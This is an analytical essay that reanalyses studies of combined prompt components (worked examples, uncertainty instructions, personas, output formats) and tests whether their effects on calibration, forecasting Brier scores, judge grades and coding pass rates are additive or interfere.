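The combined prompt (COM) contains both the worked example and the uncertainty instruction. They are in different parts of the prompt, so combining them required no changes to either.

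### The effect size ratio and the Calibration Deviation Score

All four prompts preserved the direction of the ten effects and changed only their size, which Mühlenbernd measures with the effect size ratio (ESR):

$$\text{ESR} = \frac{|\Delta_M|}{|\Delta_H|}$$

For a main effect, $\Delta_M$ is the model's average rating of precise speakers minus its average rating of approximate ones, and $\Delta_H$ is the same difference in the human ratings. For a context effect, each $\Delta$ is how much that difference changes between the casual situation and the demanding one. A ratio of 1 means the model's effect exactly matches the human effect, and a ratio above 1 means it is exaggerated. The invented figures below show how one set of competence ratings produces two ratios.

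| | Gap with the insurance agent | Gap with the friend | Main effect (average gap) | Context effect (difference between gaps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| ESR | | | 2.25 | 1.5 |

The Calibration Deviation Score (CDS) is the average distance of these ratios from 1:

$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{ESR}_i - 1\right|$$

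For the two effects in the table, it is the average of 1.25 and 0.5, which is 0.875. The study averages over all ten human effects, and a lower value is better.

The score penalises exaggeration more heavily than understatement. An understated effect can be off by at most 1, because the ratio can't go below zero, but an exaggerated effect can be off by any amount. A model that gave every speaker the same rating would have a CDS of 1, which is better than Gemini's score with the minimal prompt, even though those ratings would contain no information about the speakers. The separate check on direction would catch this case, but not a prompt that only pushes all ratings towards the middle of the scale.

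CDS also ignores the overall level of the ratings, so it would be zero for a model that rated every speaker one point higher than people did. Two other measures in the study are sensitive to such errors. The root mean square error (RMSE) is a typical distance between the model's average ratings and the human ones, in points on the seven-point scale, and it gives large errors more weight. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is 1 when the two sets of ratings are identical and falls if they differ in order, spread or level.

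### What each prompt did

| CDS (lower is better) | Minimal | Example only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.393 | 0.348 | 0.402 | 0.304 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.538 | 0.720 | 0.310 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.480 | 2.094 | 0.848 | 1.338 |

The instruction greatly reduced the exaggeration in Claude's and Gemini's ratings but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's, which were the least exaggerated to begin with. The example slightly improved GPT-4o-mini's ratings but made the other two models' ratings worse. For Claude, the error in the main effects rose from 0.845 to 1.235, while the error in the context effects fell a little, from 0.231 to 0.205. For Gemini, both errors rose.

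Mühlenbernd concludes that only the combined prompt improved on the minimal prompt for every model on all four measures of calibration (RMSE, CCC, CDS for main effects, and CDS for context effects). But it left Gemini far worse calibrated than the instruction alone did (1.338 against 0.848), and it was also worse than the instruction alone on Claude's context effects. Mühlenbernd takes this as a sign that the two components "are not fully additive" and that the example partly interferes with the instruction.

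### Do the components interfere?

For Gemini, the worked example alone raised CDS by 0.614, where a higher score is worse. Adding the example to the uncertainty instruction raised CDS by 0.490, from 0.848 to 1.338, so the example did less harm with the instruction than without it.

The table shows the same calculation for the other models and measures. Mühlenbernd doesn't report additive predictions, but they can be calculated from the published scores with the formula given earlier. Each cell shows the predicted score, then the combined prompt's actual score.

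| Predicted → observed | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDS, all ten effects | 0.357 → 0.304 | 0.492 → 0.312 | 1.462 → 1.338 |
| CDS, main effects | 0.338 → 0.259 | 0.844 → 0.395 | 1.354 → 1.241 |
| CDS, context effects | 0.376 → 0.349 | 0.141 → 0.228 | 1.569 → 1.434 |
| RMSE | 0.355 → 0.547 | 0.659 → 0.576 | 1.226 → 1.125 |
| CCC (higher is better) | 0.863 → 0.786 | 0.763 → 0.804 | 0.634 → 0.659 |

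On overall CDS, the combined prompt did better than predicted for all three models. The largest difference was for Claude, where the example added 0.182 to the error on its own but only 0.002 when combined with the instruction. The instruction seems to have prevented the example from exaggerating Claude's ratings, which is the opposite of interference.

Gemini's result is less secure because it depends on how one expects the components to combine. The example alone raised its CDS by 41%, and the instruction alone lowered it by 43%. If each kept its proportional effect, as in the Bliss model from pharmacology, the combined prompt would score 1.200, and the actual score of 1.338 would count as interference. But each component may instead multiply the size of Gemini's effects, rather than their distance from the human ones. In that case, if all ten effects were exaggerated, the predicted score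 would be roughly 1.31, close to the actual score.

Gemini's scores are therefore consistent with slight synergy, slight interference or no interaction. Even the least favourable of the three predictions accounts for about 70% of the gap between the combined prompt and the instruction alone, so most of the apparent interference is harm that the example does by itself. A developer using Gemini should still leave the example out, but rewriting the two components to fit together better might not help much.

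Three cells in the table fall short of the additive prediction. Claude's context effects are the most interesting, because each component alone reduced this error (from 0.231 to 0.205 and 0.167), but together they left it at 0.228. The proportional prediction is 0.148, so changing the scale doesn't remove the shortfall. The components could really be interfering with each other, but the errors are small, and the combination could also have overshot, making the effects too small. The signs of the deviations would show which, but CDS discards them. Anyone can recover the signs from the models' ratings, which Mühlenbernd has made public.

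The other two exceptions are GPT-4o-mini's RMSE and CCC. The example alone cut the RMSE from 0.811 to 0.565 and the instruction alone cut it to 0.601, but the two together cut it to 0.547, well above the predicted 0.355. On CCC, the combined prompt was slightly worse than the example alone (0.786 against 0.812).

These shortfalls could have arisen without any conflict between the components, because the second may have had little left to correct, as with MetaFaith's claim of insight and phrase list. For example, if either component alone was enough to stop GPT-4o-mini rating most speakers too low, that would also explain why its RMSE was worse than predicted while its CDS, which ignores the overall level of the ratings, was better. The published averages can't confirm this explanation, but the individual ratings could.

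### Is the combined prompt the only one that works for every model?

Only the combined prompt beat the minimal prompt in all twelve comparisons, which covered four measures for each of three models. The instruction alone beat the minimal prompt in eleven, and the example alone did so in seven.

The uncertainty instruction failed to lower CDS only for GPT-4o-mini's main effects, where it rose from 0.325 to 0.360. The combined prompt's smallest reduction was for Claude's context effects, from 0.231 to 0.228. If that score had been 0.004 higher, both prompts would have lowered CDS in eleven cases, and there would be no headline finding about the combined prompt. Mühlenbernd gives no confidence intervals for these differences, and the models produced their ratings with randomness switched on, so the 0.003 reduction may well be noise. The 0.035 increase under the instruction may be noise too.

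The number of improvements also doesn't show their size. For Gemini, the instruction alone reduced CDS by 0.632 and the combined prompt reduced it by 0.142, but each counts as one improvement. The count leaves out rank correlation, which measures how closely a model's ordering of speakers matches people's. GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation fell from 0.856 to 0.832 with the combined prompt. The combined prompt was therefore not better in every respect, although Mühlenbernd has a good reason for treating order separately from calibration.

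The human ratings are also uncertain. Mühlenbernd compared the models with both individual participants and the averages, and the two sets of errors imply that individual ratings varied around their averages with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With about 93 people in each combination of wording and situation, the standard error of a human context effect is roughly 0.27 points. An effect that was only just significant would be about 0.53 points, with a 95% interval from nearly zero to a little over one. If a model's effect were one point, it would be 1.9 times the estimated human effect, but the ratio would be 1.0 if the true human effect were also one point.

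All four prompts share the same human figures, so this doesn't favour any of them, but the score can depend heavily on whichever human effects are small. Several of Gemini's ratios were above 4.5. A single context effect with a ratio of 4.5 adds 0.7 to the average over five, which is more than Gemini's context-effect score under the instruction alone (0.671). The gap on context effects between the instruction alone and the combined prompt is 0.763, and a change in one ratio from 1.0 to 4.8 would be enough to produce it.

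The number of dialogues matters more than the number of ratings. Ten ratings of the bicycle dialogue reduce the noise in the result for that dialogue, but they don't show how the prompt would perform on a seventh dialogue. Computing an interval that allows for this would require resampling whole dialogues, and with only six of them the interval would probably be wide.

### What else differed between the prompts?

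Even if the differences are real, they may not come from reasoning about alternatives and motives, because each component changed several things at once.

The worked example judges an approximate answer favourably and shows a rating of 6. A model could learn from it that vague answers are polite, or only that 6 is a normal rating. *Anchoring* is the tendency of a judgement to stay close to a number the judge has already seen. If the 6 anchored every rating equally, it would shift the overall level of the ratings without changing the gaps between speakers. GPT-4o-mini's scores fit this, since the example lowered its RMSE a lot and its CDS very little. But the uncertainty instruction had much the same effect without showing any score, so this pattern is weak evidence of anchoring.

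The example increased the exaggeration in Gemini's ratings and in Claude's main effects. Anchoring does not explain this harm well either. If the example had taught the models to rate approximate speakers more favourably, those speakers' ratings should have risen, narrowing the gap with precise speakers. The example may have drawn the models' attention to the word "about", so that they gave it more weight regardless of the conclusion in the example.

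There is separate evidence that scored examples can reduce one kind of error and leave another in place. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) had models rate images on a clinical scale from 0 to 5, with and without 30 scored examples, five for each level. The examples cut the average error from 0.67 to 0.56 points, but the models still avoided the ends of the scale, even though the examples covered them. This is the opposite of Gemini's exaggeration. Mühlenbernd's prompt has only one example, with one score near the top.

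The instruction has a confound that may matter more. It asks for a "balanced" evaluation, which could lead a model to choose less extreme numbers without considering anyone's motives. Less extreme numbers lower CDS for a model that exaggerates effects, but should raise it for a model whose effects are already about right or too small. GPT-4o-mini, the only such model, did get slightly worse on main effects. However, pulling all ratings equally towards the middle would not change the order of the speakers. The rank correlation between Claude's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.849 to 0.920 with the instruction, so it probably did more than that, at least for Claude.

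It is also unclear how much reasoning the instruction produced. The prompt includes an instruction to list reasons briefly, but it ends with "Give only the number, no other text." A model that obeys the last line can't write the list. According to Google's developer documentation page *Gemini thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons before it replies, so it could have listed reasons in its hidden reasoning. GPT-4o-mini has no hidden reasoning stage and had to give its number immediately. Claude Sonnet 4 can run with or without one, and Mühlenbernd doesn't specify which applied.

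This might be why the instruction helped Gemini most and GPT-4o-mini not at all. But GPT-4o-mini was also the best calibrated model to begin with, so it may have had less room to improve, and three models are too few to separate the two explanations. The number-only rule also affects the worked example, which shows reasoning that leads to an answer, while the model has to answer without showing any.

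The worked example and the uncertainty instruction partly contradict each other. The example section ends by asking the model to answer "based only on the information given", but the instruction then asks it to think of reasons that the dialogue never mentions. The example also does what the instruction warns against, because it settles on one interpretation of Sam's answer and never considers that Sam might not know the exact time. If the components do interfere with each other, these contradictions are a simpler possible explanation than a general property of worked examples.

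The sample prompts in the appendix also have different questions. The minimal prompt is supposed to be about competence, but its question is how "confident" Jamie sounds, while the question in the instruction prompt is how "competent" Jamie sounds. This may be a slip in the appendix. If the models saw the prompts as printed, then at least for competence, the effect of the instruction can't be separated from the effect of the changed question.

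### The pragmatic explanation and how to test it

Mühlenbernd explains the results with the Rational Speech Act framework from pragmatics, the study of how people understand more than the literal meaning of words. In this framework, a listener assumes that the speaker had a reason for choosing one wording over others, and uses that choice to infer the speaker's knowledge and goals. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes versions in which the speaker balances being informative against social aims such as making the listener feel good. A listener who knows the facts can then infer from the speaker's words which aim mattered more.

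Invented numbers make the earlier point about forgetting and rounding concrete. Suppose a listener would give a competence rating of 3 to a speaker who has forgotten the price of the bicycle and 6 to one who remembers it but is rounding. A speaker who gives the exact price also gets 6. On hearing "about $500", the listener's rating should be an average weighted by the probability of each reason:

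$$\text{rating} = 3 \times P(\text{forgot}) + 6 \times P(\text{rounding})$$

Few people would round for an insurance agent, so the listener might put the chance that the speaker forgot at 80%, which gives a rating of 3.6. For a friend, the chance might be only 20%, which gives 5.4. The approximate speaker is then rated 2.4 points below the precise speaker with the agent and 0.6 points below with the friend. A listener who notices that the speaker could have been exact, and thinks only of forgetting, rates the approximate speaker at 3 in both cases. The gap is then 3 points for both, which exaggerates the main effect and removes the context effect.

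On this account, the worked example made the models more sensitive to the contrast between "$500" and "about $500" but didn't offer harmless explanations for it, and the instruction supplied them. Mühlenbernd suggests that human listeners may need both kinds of reasoning at once, and that this is why the combined prompt was the most consistent.

The first half of this explanation fits the data fairly well. The example exaggerated the main effects for Claude and Gemini, and the instruction reduced them. However, if Gemini had based its judgements only on forgetting, the example should also have weakened its context effects, but it made their exaggeration much worse. The second half fits less well. If the instruction provides what awareness of alternatives lacks, adding the example to it should help, or at least do no harm. Adding it helped GPT-4o-mini (0.402 to 0.304), made almost no difference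 to Claude (0.310 to 0.312) and badly hurt Gemini (0.848 to 1.338).

Testing more prompts could separate the pragmatic explanation from the others, and two studies of models as judges used designs that could be copied. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) added a scored example to the prompt in four variants: a good response, a bad one, one of each, and one from an unrelated category. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compared a plain prompt, one that mentioned an earlier round of revision, and one that also gave a randomly chosen earlier score. The difference between the last two shows the effect of the score itself, apart from the mention of revision.

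| Extra condition for Mühlenbernd's experiment | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| A request to consider what else the speaker could have said, with no example | Thinking about alternatives from seeing an example |
| An equally long example that has nothing to do with precision, also rated 6 | The example's subject from its length and score |
| The same example rated 2, or with no rating | The example's score from its reasoning |
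| An example that weighs two or three reasons for Sam's answer | A conflict in content from a general problem with examples |
| A request for a balanced evaluation, with nothing about motives | Reasoning about motives from a preference for middling ratings |
| The instruction with room to write the reasons before the number | Working through the reasons from merely being told to |

The first condition tests the pragmatic account most directly. If thinking about alternatives exaggerates social judgements, simply asking Gemini to think about them should make its ratings worse, as the example did. If the ratings hardly change, something else about the example made them worse, and the second and third conditions would help to show whether it was the subject or the score.

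The fourth condition is the most important for testing interference. An example that considers several reasons would agree with the instruction, and it should replace the line about using only the information given. The example would need to be tested both alone and with the instruction, because a better example might do less harm by itself. The result would suggest a conflict between the original components only if the combined score improved by more than the score for the example alone.

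## Do combined prompts beat their parts in forecasting, grading and coding?

Mühlenbernd's experiment used only six dialogues and one pair of components. Larger studies have combined other components in forecasting, grading and coding. Most measure accuracy or agreement with people rather than the calibration of stated confidence, so they provide better evidence about how components combine than about how combining them affects calibration.

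### Forecasting: one change at a time

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 each added or changed one thing. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) answered each question under each prompt. The researchers compared each prompt's Brier scores with the control prompt's, using a statistical model that allows for differences between questions and between models.

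| Change to the prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Ask in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| List three kinds of uncertainty | −0.005 |
| Play a highly accurate "superforecaster" | −0.001 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 |
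| Show three worked examples of forecasts | +0.007 |
| Simulate a dialogue between two people who disagree | +0.009 |
| Start with a probability and update it by Bayes' rule | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033 |

For scale, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. Only the last two effects in the table were statistically significant after a correction for the number of prompts tested, and in both cases the prompt made the forecasts worse.

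The warning against overconfidence hardly changed how confident the models' forecasts were, with an average distance from 50% of 13.7 percentage points with the warning and 13.4 without it. The null result therefore doesn't show what would happen if a prompt did make the models more cautious. The Bayesian prompt produced the most extreme forecasts, 19.9 points from 50%, and overconfidence may partly explain why it made forecasts worse. It can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts further from 50% (17.2 points) without making them worse.

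The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't, so an improvement of 0.011 could come from either.

### All seven forecasting pairs fell short

For a second study, the researchers built combined prompts from nine of the changes that had looked helpful. They used the same 100 questions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Each prediction below is the sum of the published effects of a combined prompt's parts.

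| Pair | Effects of the parts | Additive prediction | Pair's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 similar cases + step by step | −0.014, −0.011 | −0.025 | −0.008 |
| Step by step + "Take a deep breath" | −0.011, −0.005 | −0.016 | −0.006 |
| Base rate + 100 similar cases | −0.011, −0.014 | −0.025 | −0.004 |
| State a guiding principle + imagine scenarios | −0.011, −0.007 | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Repeat the question + step by step | −0.006, −0.011 | −0.017 | 0.000 |
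| Base rate + step by step | −0.011, −0.011 | −0.022 | 0.000 |
| Imagine scenarios + explain success and failure | −0.007, −0.008 | −0.015 | +0.004 |

Every pair did worse than the additive prediction and worse than its better part alone. Longer prompts also did worse than the additive prediction. A prompt with five components drawn from research on human judgement had an effect of −0.009, while the effects of its parts add up to −0.049. A prompt with eight components had an effect of −0.006, compared with a sum of −0.077.

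Interference could explain why all seven pairs fell short, but so could the way the researchers chose the parts. Their main analysis had found no helpful prompts, so they picked the nine that did best in a simpler, less robust analysis. Some of those nine probably owed part of their apparent benefit to luck, which inflates the additive predictions. If the true effects were half as large as the measured ones, the average prediction for a pair would shrink from −0.020 to −0.010, compared with an actual average of −0.002.

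The two sets of estimates also have different baselines. The published effects average almost exactly zero across the 37 changes in the first study and across the 18 in the second, which suggests that each effect is measured against the average prompt in its own study, not against the control. The paper also gives the raw differences from the control, which are lower than the published effects by about 0.005 in the first study and 0.008 in the second. By the raw differences, all seven pairs beat the control, and on average they fall short of their better part by 0.006 instead of 0.009. The pair that combines step-by-step reasoning with a deep breath comes within 0.001 of step-by-step reasoning alone.

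The raw figures still show an average gap of 0.019 to the additive prediction, but they may explain part of it. Telling a model to take a deep breath and printing the question twice each improved the raw score by 0.009, although neither adds information. If almost any extra text helps by that much, or if the control's forecasts scored badly by chance, the additive prediction counts the same 0.009 twice. That would account for nearly half the gap without any interference.

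Some of the pairs also make nearly the same request twice. A model that has just considered how often similar events have happened gains little from being asked about 100 similar cases. Together, those two requests may also have kept their full effect on the forecasts and lowered them past the best level. Each alone lowered the average forecast from 45% to about 43%, and the prompt with both averaged 38%, below the 40% expected from adding their separate effects. The comparison is rough because the 38% includes o1 and o1-mini, and o1's forecasts were the lowest of any model in the second study.

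The change of models could also matter because o1 and o1-mini already reason without being told to. An instruction to reason step by step might help them less, which would weaken the pairs' average. This effect was probably small, since the researchers describe the reasoning models' results as largely identical to the others'.

The published effects are also noisy, each with a standard error of about 0.005. If the errors are independent, the difference between a pair and its better part has a standard error of nearly 0.008, so even the largest such difference, 0.012, is less than two standard errors. A few pairs differ from the additive prediction by about two standard errors, but this doesn't account for how the researchers chose the parts. They also collected only one forecast per model, question and prompt. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system,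 found that scores from single forecasts varied a lot even when averaged over 1,610 questions.

The results give a developer no reason to stack these components. They are weak evidence that the components get in each other's way.

### Grading: correcting a judge one instruction at a time

Unlike forecasts, which have a right answer, grades can usually be compared only with other people's opinions. Yamamoto and Kuroki designed PRISM to bring a model's grades for text closer to human ratings. The model first gives the text an overall score. It then scores the text twice more, once with an added instruction to give one quality more weight than usual and once with an instruction to give it less.

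In one recorded case, GPT-5.6-sol gave a one-sentence summary of a football article 6 out of 10. With more weight on how much of the important content the summary covered, the score fell to 5. With less weight on coverage, it rose to 7. For each quality $k$, PRISM records both changes as

$$\Delta_k^+ = s_k^{\text{more}} - s_0 \qquad \Delta_k^- = s_0 - s_k^{\text{less}}$$

where $s_0$ is the original score. In the example both equal −1. These changes show how the judge responds to an instruction, but not whether the original 6 was too high. PRISM learns that from texts that people have already rated. It fits coefficients $\beta$ by ridge regression, a kind of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, so that the recorded changes predict how far the judge's scores depart from the human ones. The corrected score is then

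$$\hat{y} = s_0 - \sum_k \left(\beta_k^+ \Delta_k^+ + \beta_k^- \Delta_k^-\right)$$

If the judge gives coverage less weight than people do, the coefficients for coverage will tend to be negative. If both were, say, −0.5, the summary's corrected score would be 5.

Yamamoto and Kuroki measured success by rank correlation with human ratings. For news summaries, the correction raised the correlation from 0.654 to 0.705 for a judge called Jev and from 0.693 to 0.706 for GPT-5.6-sol. The gains were larger for short stories, from 0.459 to 0.599 for Jev and from 0.462 to 0.546 for GPT-5.6-sol. They call this calibration, but rank correlation measures only how closely the judge's ranking of the texts matches the human ranking.

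### What happens when a judge gets two instructions?

PRISM's correction puts each instruction in a separate prompt. In an additional experiment, Yamamoto and Kuroki put two instructions in the same prompt. They used Jev-1.13, which gives a probability for each of five score levels, so that its average score can move by small amounts. It scored 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. The instructions covered six qualities (length, concrete detail, reuse of the article's wording, repetition, formality and hedging), which make 15 pairs. For each pair, the prompts covered all four combinations of more or less weight on the two qualities.

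This isn't quite the two-by-two design described earlier, because every prompt contains both instructions and only their directions change. The interaction is

$$I = \frac{s_{++} - s_{+-} - s_{-+} + s_{--}}{4}$$

where the signs show whether the prompt asks for more or less weight on each quality. It is zero if a change of emphasis on length moves the score equally whatever the prompt requests for formality. Across the 15 pairs, the root mean square of the interaction was 0.30 of that of the main effects when the prompts asked for "slightly" more or less weight, and 0.34 with the standard wording.

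An interaction a third the size of the main effects is large. If both main effects are 0.06 points and the interaction is 0.02, switching the first instruction from less to more raises the score by 0.16 when the second is set to more, but by only 0.08 when it is set to less.

A root mean square can't be negative, so noise alone could produce an apparent interaction. To guard against this, the researchers ran everything twice and multiplied each summary's interaction in one run by its interaction in the other, so that random errors cancel on average. They plot 95% intervals for the ratios but don't print the values.

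They also compared each instruction's effect when combined with another instruction to its effect alone, which is closer to what a developer would want to know. Adding a second instruction substantially weakened the first. Measured in the direction it had when the instruction was used alone, the effect kept 81% of its strength with the mild wording and 63% with the standard wording.

Neither result shows interference, because the experiment compared Jev's scores with each other, not with human ratings. If a judge overreacts to an instruction about length, a weaker reaction might bring its scores closer to human ratings. Naming a quality also affects the scores. An instruction to weight a quality "exactly as heavily as you normally would" moved them 1.2 to 3.1 times as much as neutral advice to take time and be fair. An experiment that adds a second instruction should therefore include a version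 that names the quality without asking for a change.

### Average scores can hide changes in individual grades

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) found almost no interaction in a similar task. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts under all eight combinations of three changes to its instructions. The changes put accuracy first among the criteria, asked for a verdict without reasoning, and described the task as coding assistance. A score from 0 to 100 measured how strongly the judge favoured one of the two models, so a higher score doesn't mean a better judgement.

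Asking for the verdict alone lowered the score by 4.09 points, and putting accuracy first lowered it by 0.49. Together they lowered it by 3.96 points, compared with the 4.58 predicted by adding their separate effects. The other three combinations came within 0.4 points of their predictions. When Yorke reran the unchanged default prompt, the score changed by about one point, so none of these differences can be distinguished from noise.

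Individual verdicts were much less stable. Rerunning the default prompt changed the winner, or switched between a win and a tie, on 21.2% of the prompts. Putting accuracy first changed the verdicts on 26.9%, although the overall score barely moved. A researcher who ran each prompt once would have attributed all of those changes to the new criteria, when most would have happened anyway.

This result doesn't conflict with the interactions in Jev's scores. Yamamoto and Kuroki subtracted any shift shared by all the summaries of an article, so they measured only how instructions changed the scores of some summaries relative to others. An overall score includes the shared shift, but changes to individual verdicts cancel out when they go in different directions. Two instructions can therefore have additive effects on average and still interact on particular answers. Those interactions would matter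 to a student waiting for a mark, though perhaps not to someone ranking two models.

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, studied combined prompts using 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They created 27 prompts by crossing three levels of detail in the marking criteria, three levels of help with calibration and three ways of arriving at a mark. The prompts gave either no help with calibration, the usual distribution of grades, or that distribution plus a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle.

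On the 153 assignments set aside for choosing prompts, each model came closest to the human marks with a different prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 did best when it was given the grade distribution but no criteria, and chose a degree class before a mark. Gemini 3 Flash also did best with the distribution and no criteria, but scored the work one aspect at a time. GPT-5.4 did best with the distribution, condensed criteria and the warning. None of the three did best with the university's full marking criteria. Luck probably influenced which prompts won, because 27 were compared on only 153 assignments.

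On the other 608 assignments, all three models marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low, including GPT-5.4, even though its prompt warned about this problem. Its marks might have been worse without the warning, but the warning always came with the grade distribution, so the study can't isolate its effect. Corsi and colleagues also found that the models' stated confidence in each mark was uninformative.

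### Coding: gains that did not add up

The clearest evidence that the effects of prompt components don't simply add up comes from coding, where tests show whether an answer works. Jadhav and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 164 Python problems under 27 prompts. The prompts covered every combination of an output format (none, JSON or XML), a persona (none, a developer or a senior Python expert) and a note of urgency (none, moderate importance, or an emergency with jobs at stake). For the eight combinations that included all three components, the table shows how far results differed from the prediction made by adding the components' separate effects.

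| Model | Pass rate with no additions | Range over 27 prompts | Average departure from prediction | Combinations more than 2 points below prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1–84.8% | −7.6 points | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0–87.8% | −4.2 points | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5–90.2% | +1.7 points | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8–90.9% | +1.3 points | 2 of 8 |
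| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8–91.5% | not calculated | not calculated |

The largest shortfall was for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. The published predictions imply that JSON alone raised its pass rate by 5.5 points and moderate urgency by 8.5, while the persona lowered it by 2.4. The model solved 73.8% with no additions, so the three together should have brought it to 85.4%. It solved 73.2%, which is 12.2 points below the prediction and almost the same as with no additions. A prediction in log-odds would also be about 85%, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the shortfall.

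Jadhav and colleagues call this departure a three-way interaction, but it includes everything the separate effects leave out. Format and urgency might interfere with each other with or without a persona, and the formula would still count that as an effect of all three. The paper doesn't separate two-way from three-way interactions, but its average pass rates for GPT-4o-mini at each level of each factor are enough to do so.

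| Components in the prompt | Average additive prediction | Average pass rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona + urgency | 79.6% | 80.6% | +1.0 |
| Format + persona | 77.1% | 78.4% | +1.3 |
| Format + urgency | 89.0% | 79.0% | −10.0 |
| All three | 86.0% | 78.4% | −7.6 |

Almost all of the shortfall comes from combining format and urgency, and the persona contributed little. The differences for the three kinds of pair add up to −7.7 points, so a three-way interaction explains almost none of the shortfall. Prompts with both a format and a note of urgency also did slightly worse on average than prompts with only one of them, so the pair does not beat its better component alone.

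One possible cause is the 512-token limit on the models' answers. Code inside JSON takes more tokens than plain code, and if urgency also made GPT-4o-mini write longer answers, some programs may have been cut off. Comparing the lengths of failed and successful answers would show whether this happened.

The researchers attribute the GPT-4.1 models' resistance to better training in following instructions. These models also had few separate gains that could fail to add up, because they solved nearly 90% of the problems without any additions to the prompt, and their average pass rate varied by less than two points across the levels of any factor. A limit on achievable pass rates probably affects GPT-4o's result too, since the highest pass rate predicted for it was 94.5%, more than any model in the study achieved with any prompt.

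A structured format raised o3-mini's average pass rate to about 88%, while JSON lowered the averages of the two GPT-4o models by nearly 3 points. The researchers suggest that o3-mini's hidden reasoning separates solving the problem from formatting the answer. However, every prompt with any addition scored at least 77%, even those that added only a persona or a note of urgency. The bare prompt's 59.8% is therefore the odd result, and something may have gone wrong with that prompt.

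The evidence for interference in GPT-4o-mini is still stronger than anything in the forecasting study, because all the prompts ran on the same problems and the shortfall appeared in all eight combinations. The main weakness is that the paper gives no confidence intervals for the interactions. Its significance tests compare pairs of prompts the researchers selected, such as the best single addition against the worst combination of three (82.9% against 73.2%, p = 0.004), and picking the extremes exaggerates the difference. The researchers also didn't ask the models for confidence figures, so the study can't show whether the combined prompts made them overconfident.

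Format and urgency each looked helpful for GPT-4o-mini, so this result shows that testing components separately to save money can be misleading. A screening experiment like the one in *TCARD*, which allows 21 runs for 15 components, can find the components with large average effects but can't estimate the interactions of all 105 pairs. Any promising combination therefore needs to be tested directly.

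### When the prompt is already good

How much a component helps also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 on identifying three psychological themes in people's writing: gratitude, finding something positive in a bad experience, and "negative core beliefs" (sweeping negative judgements about oneself or others). The researchers wrote several versions of each part of the instructions, combined them at random into 50 prompts per theme, and kept the best and worst for each model. They then added worked examples, personas, step-by-step reasoning or explanations to both.

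They scored each prompt by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive labels that human coders agree with) and recall (the share of the coders' positive labels that the model finds) into a score with a maximum of 1. Choosing the best instructions over the worst raised F1 by 0.17 on average. Adding well-chosen examples to the best instructions raised it by another 0.03. After that, adding a persona raised it by 0.01, while step-by-step reasoning and explanations slightly lowered the average. They tested the prompts on different texts from those used to choose them, so luck in the choice doesn't inflate these figures.

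The results for negative core beliefs show how much the starting instructions matter. In the "both" column, the examples include reasoning before the answer.

| Model and instructions | Neither | Examples | Step by step | Both | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, worst | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4, best | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3, worst | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
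| Llama 3.3, best | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Plain examples made up for the worst instructions with GPT-5.4, but examples with reasoning did not. The combined prompt scored 0.32 lower than predicted by adding the separate effects. The shortfall was 0.04 with the best instructions and 0.02 with Llama's worst instructions. Across all three themes, the combined prompt fell short of the prediction in eight of twelve such comparisons, matched it in two and beat it in two, with a median shortfall of 0.035.

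Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. The 0.32 is about two and a half standard errors if the errors are independent, but it is also the most extreme of twelve results. The combined prompt also changes what the examples contain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining examples with reasoning. Anglin and colleagues had chosen the examples for how well they worked without reasoning, so they may suit a reasoning prompt less well. The failure could therefore come from poor reasoning in the worked examples rather than from a general conflict between examples and reasoning.

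Explanations placed after the answers lowered GPT-5.4's score on negative core beliefs from 0.81 to 0.56 when the instructions were poor, but raised it from 0.86 to 0.91 when the instructions were good. The 0.91 was the best result for that theme, so an extra technique can occasionally help a prompt that already works.

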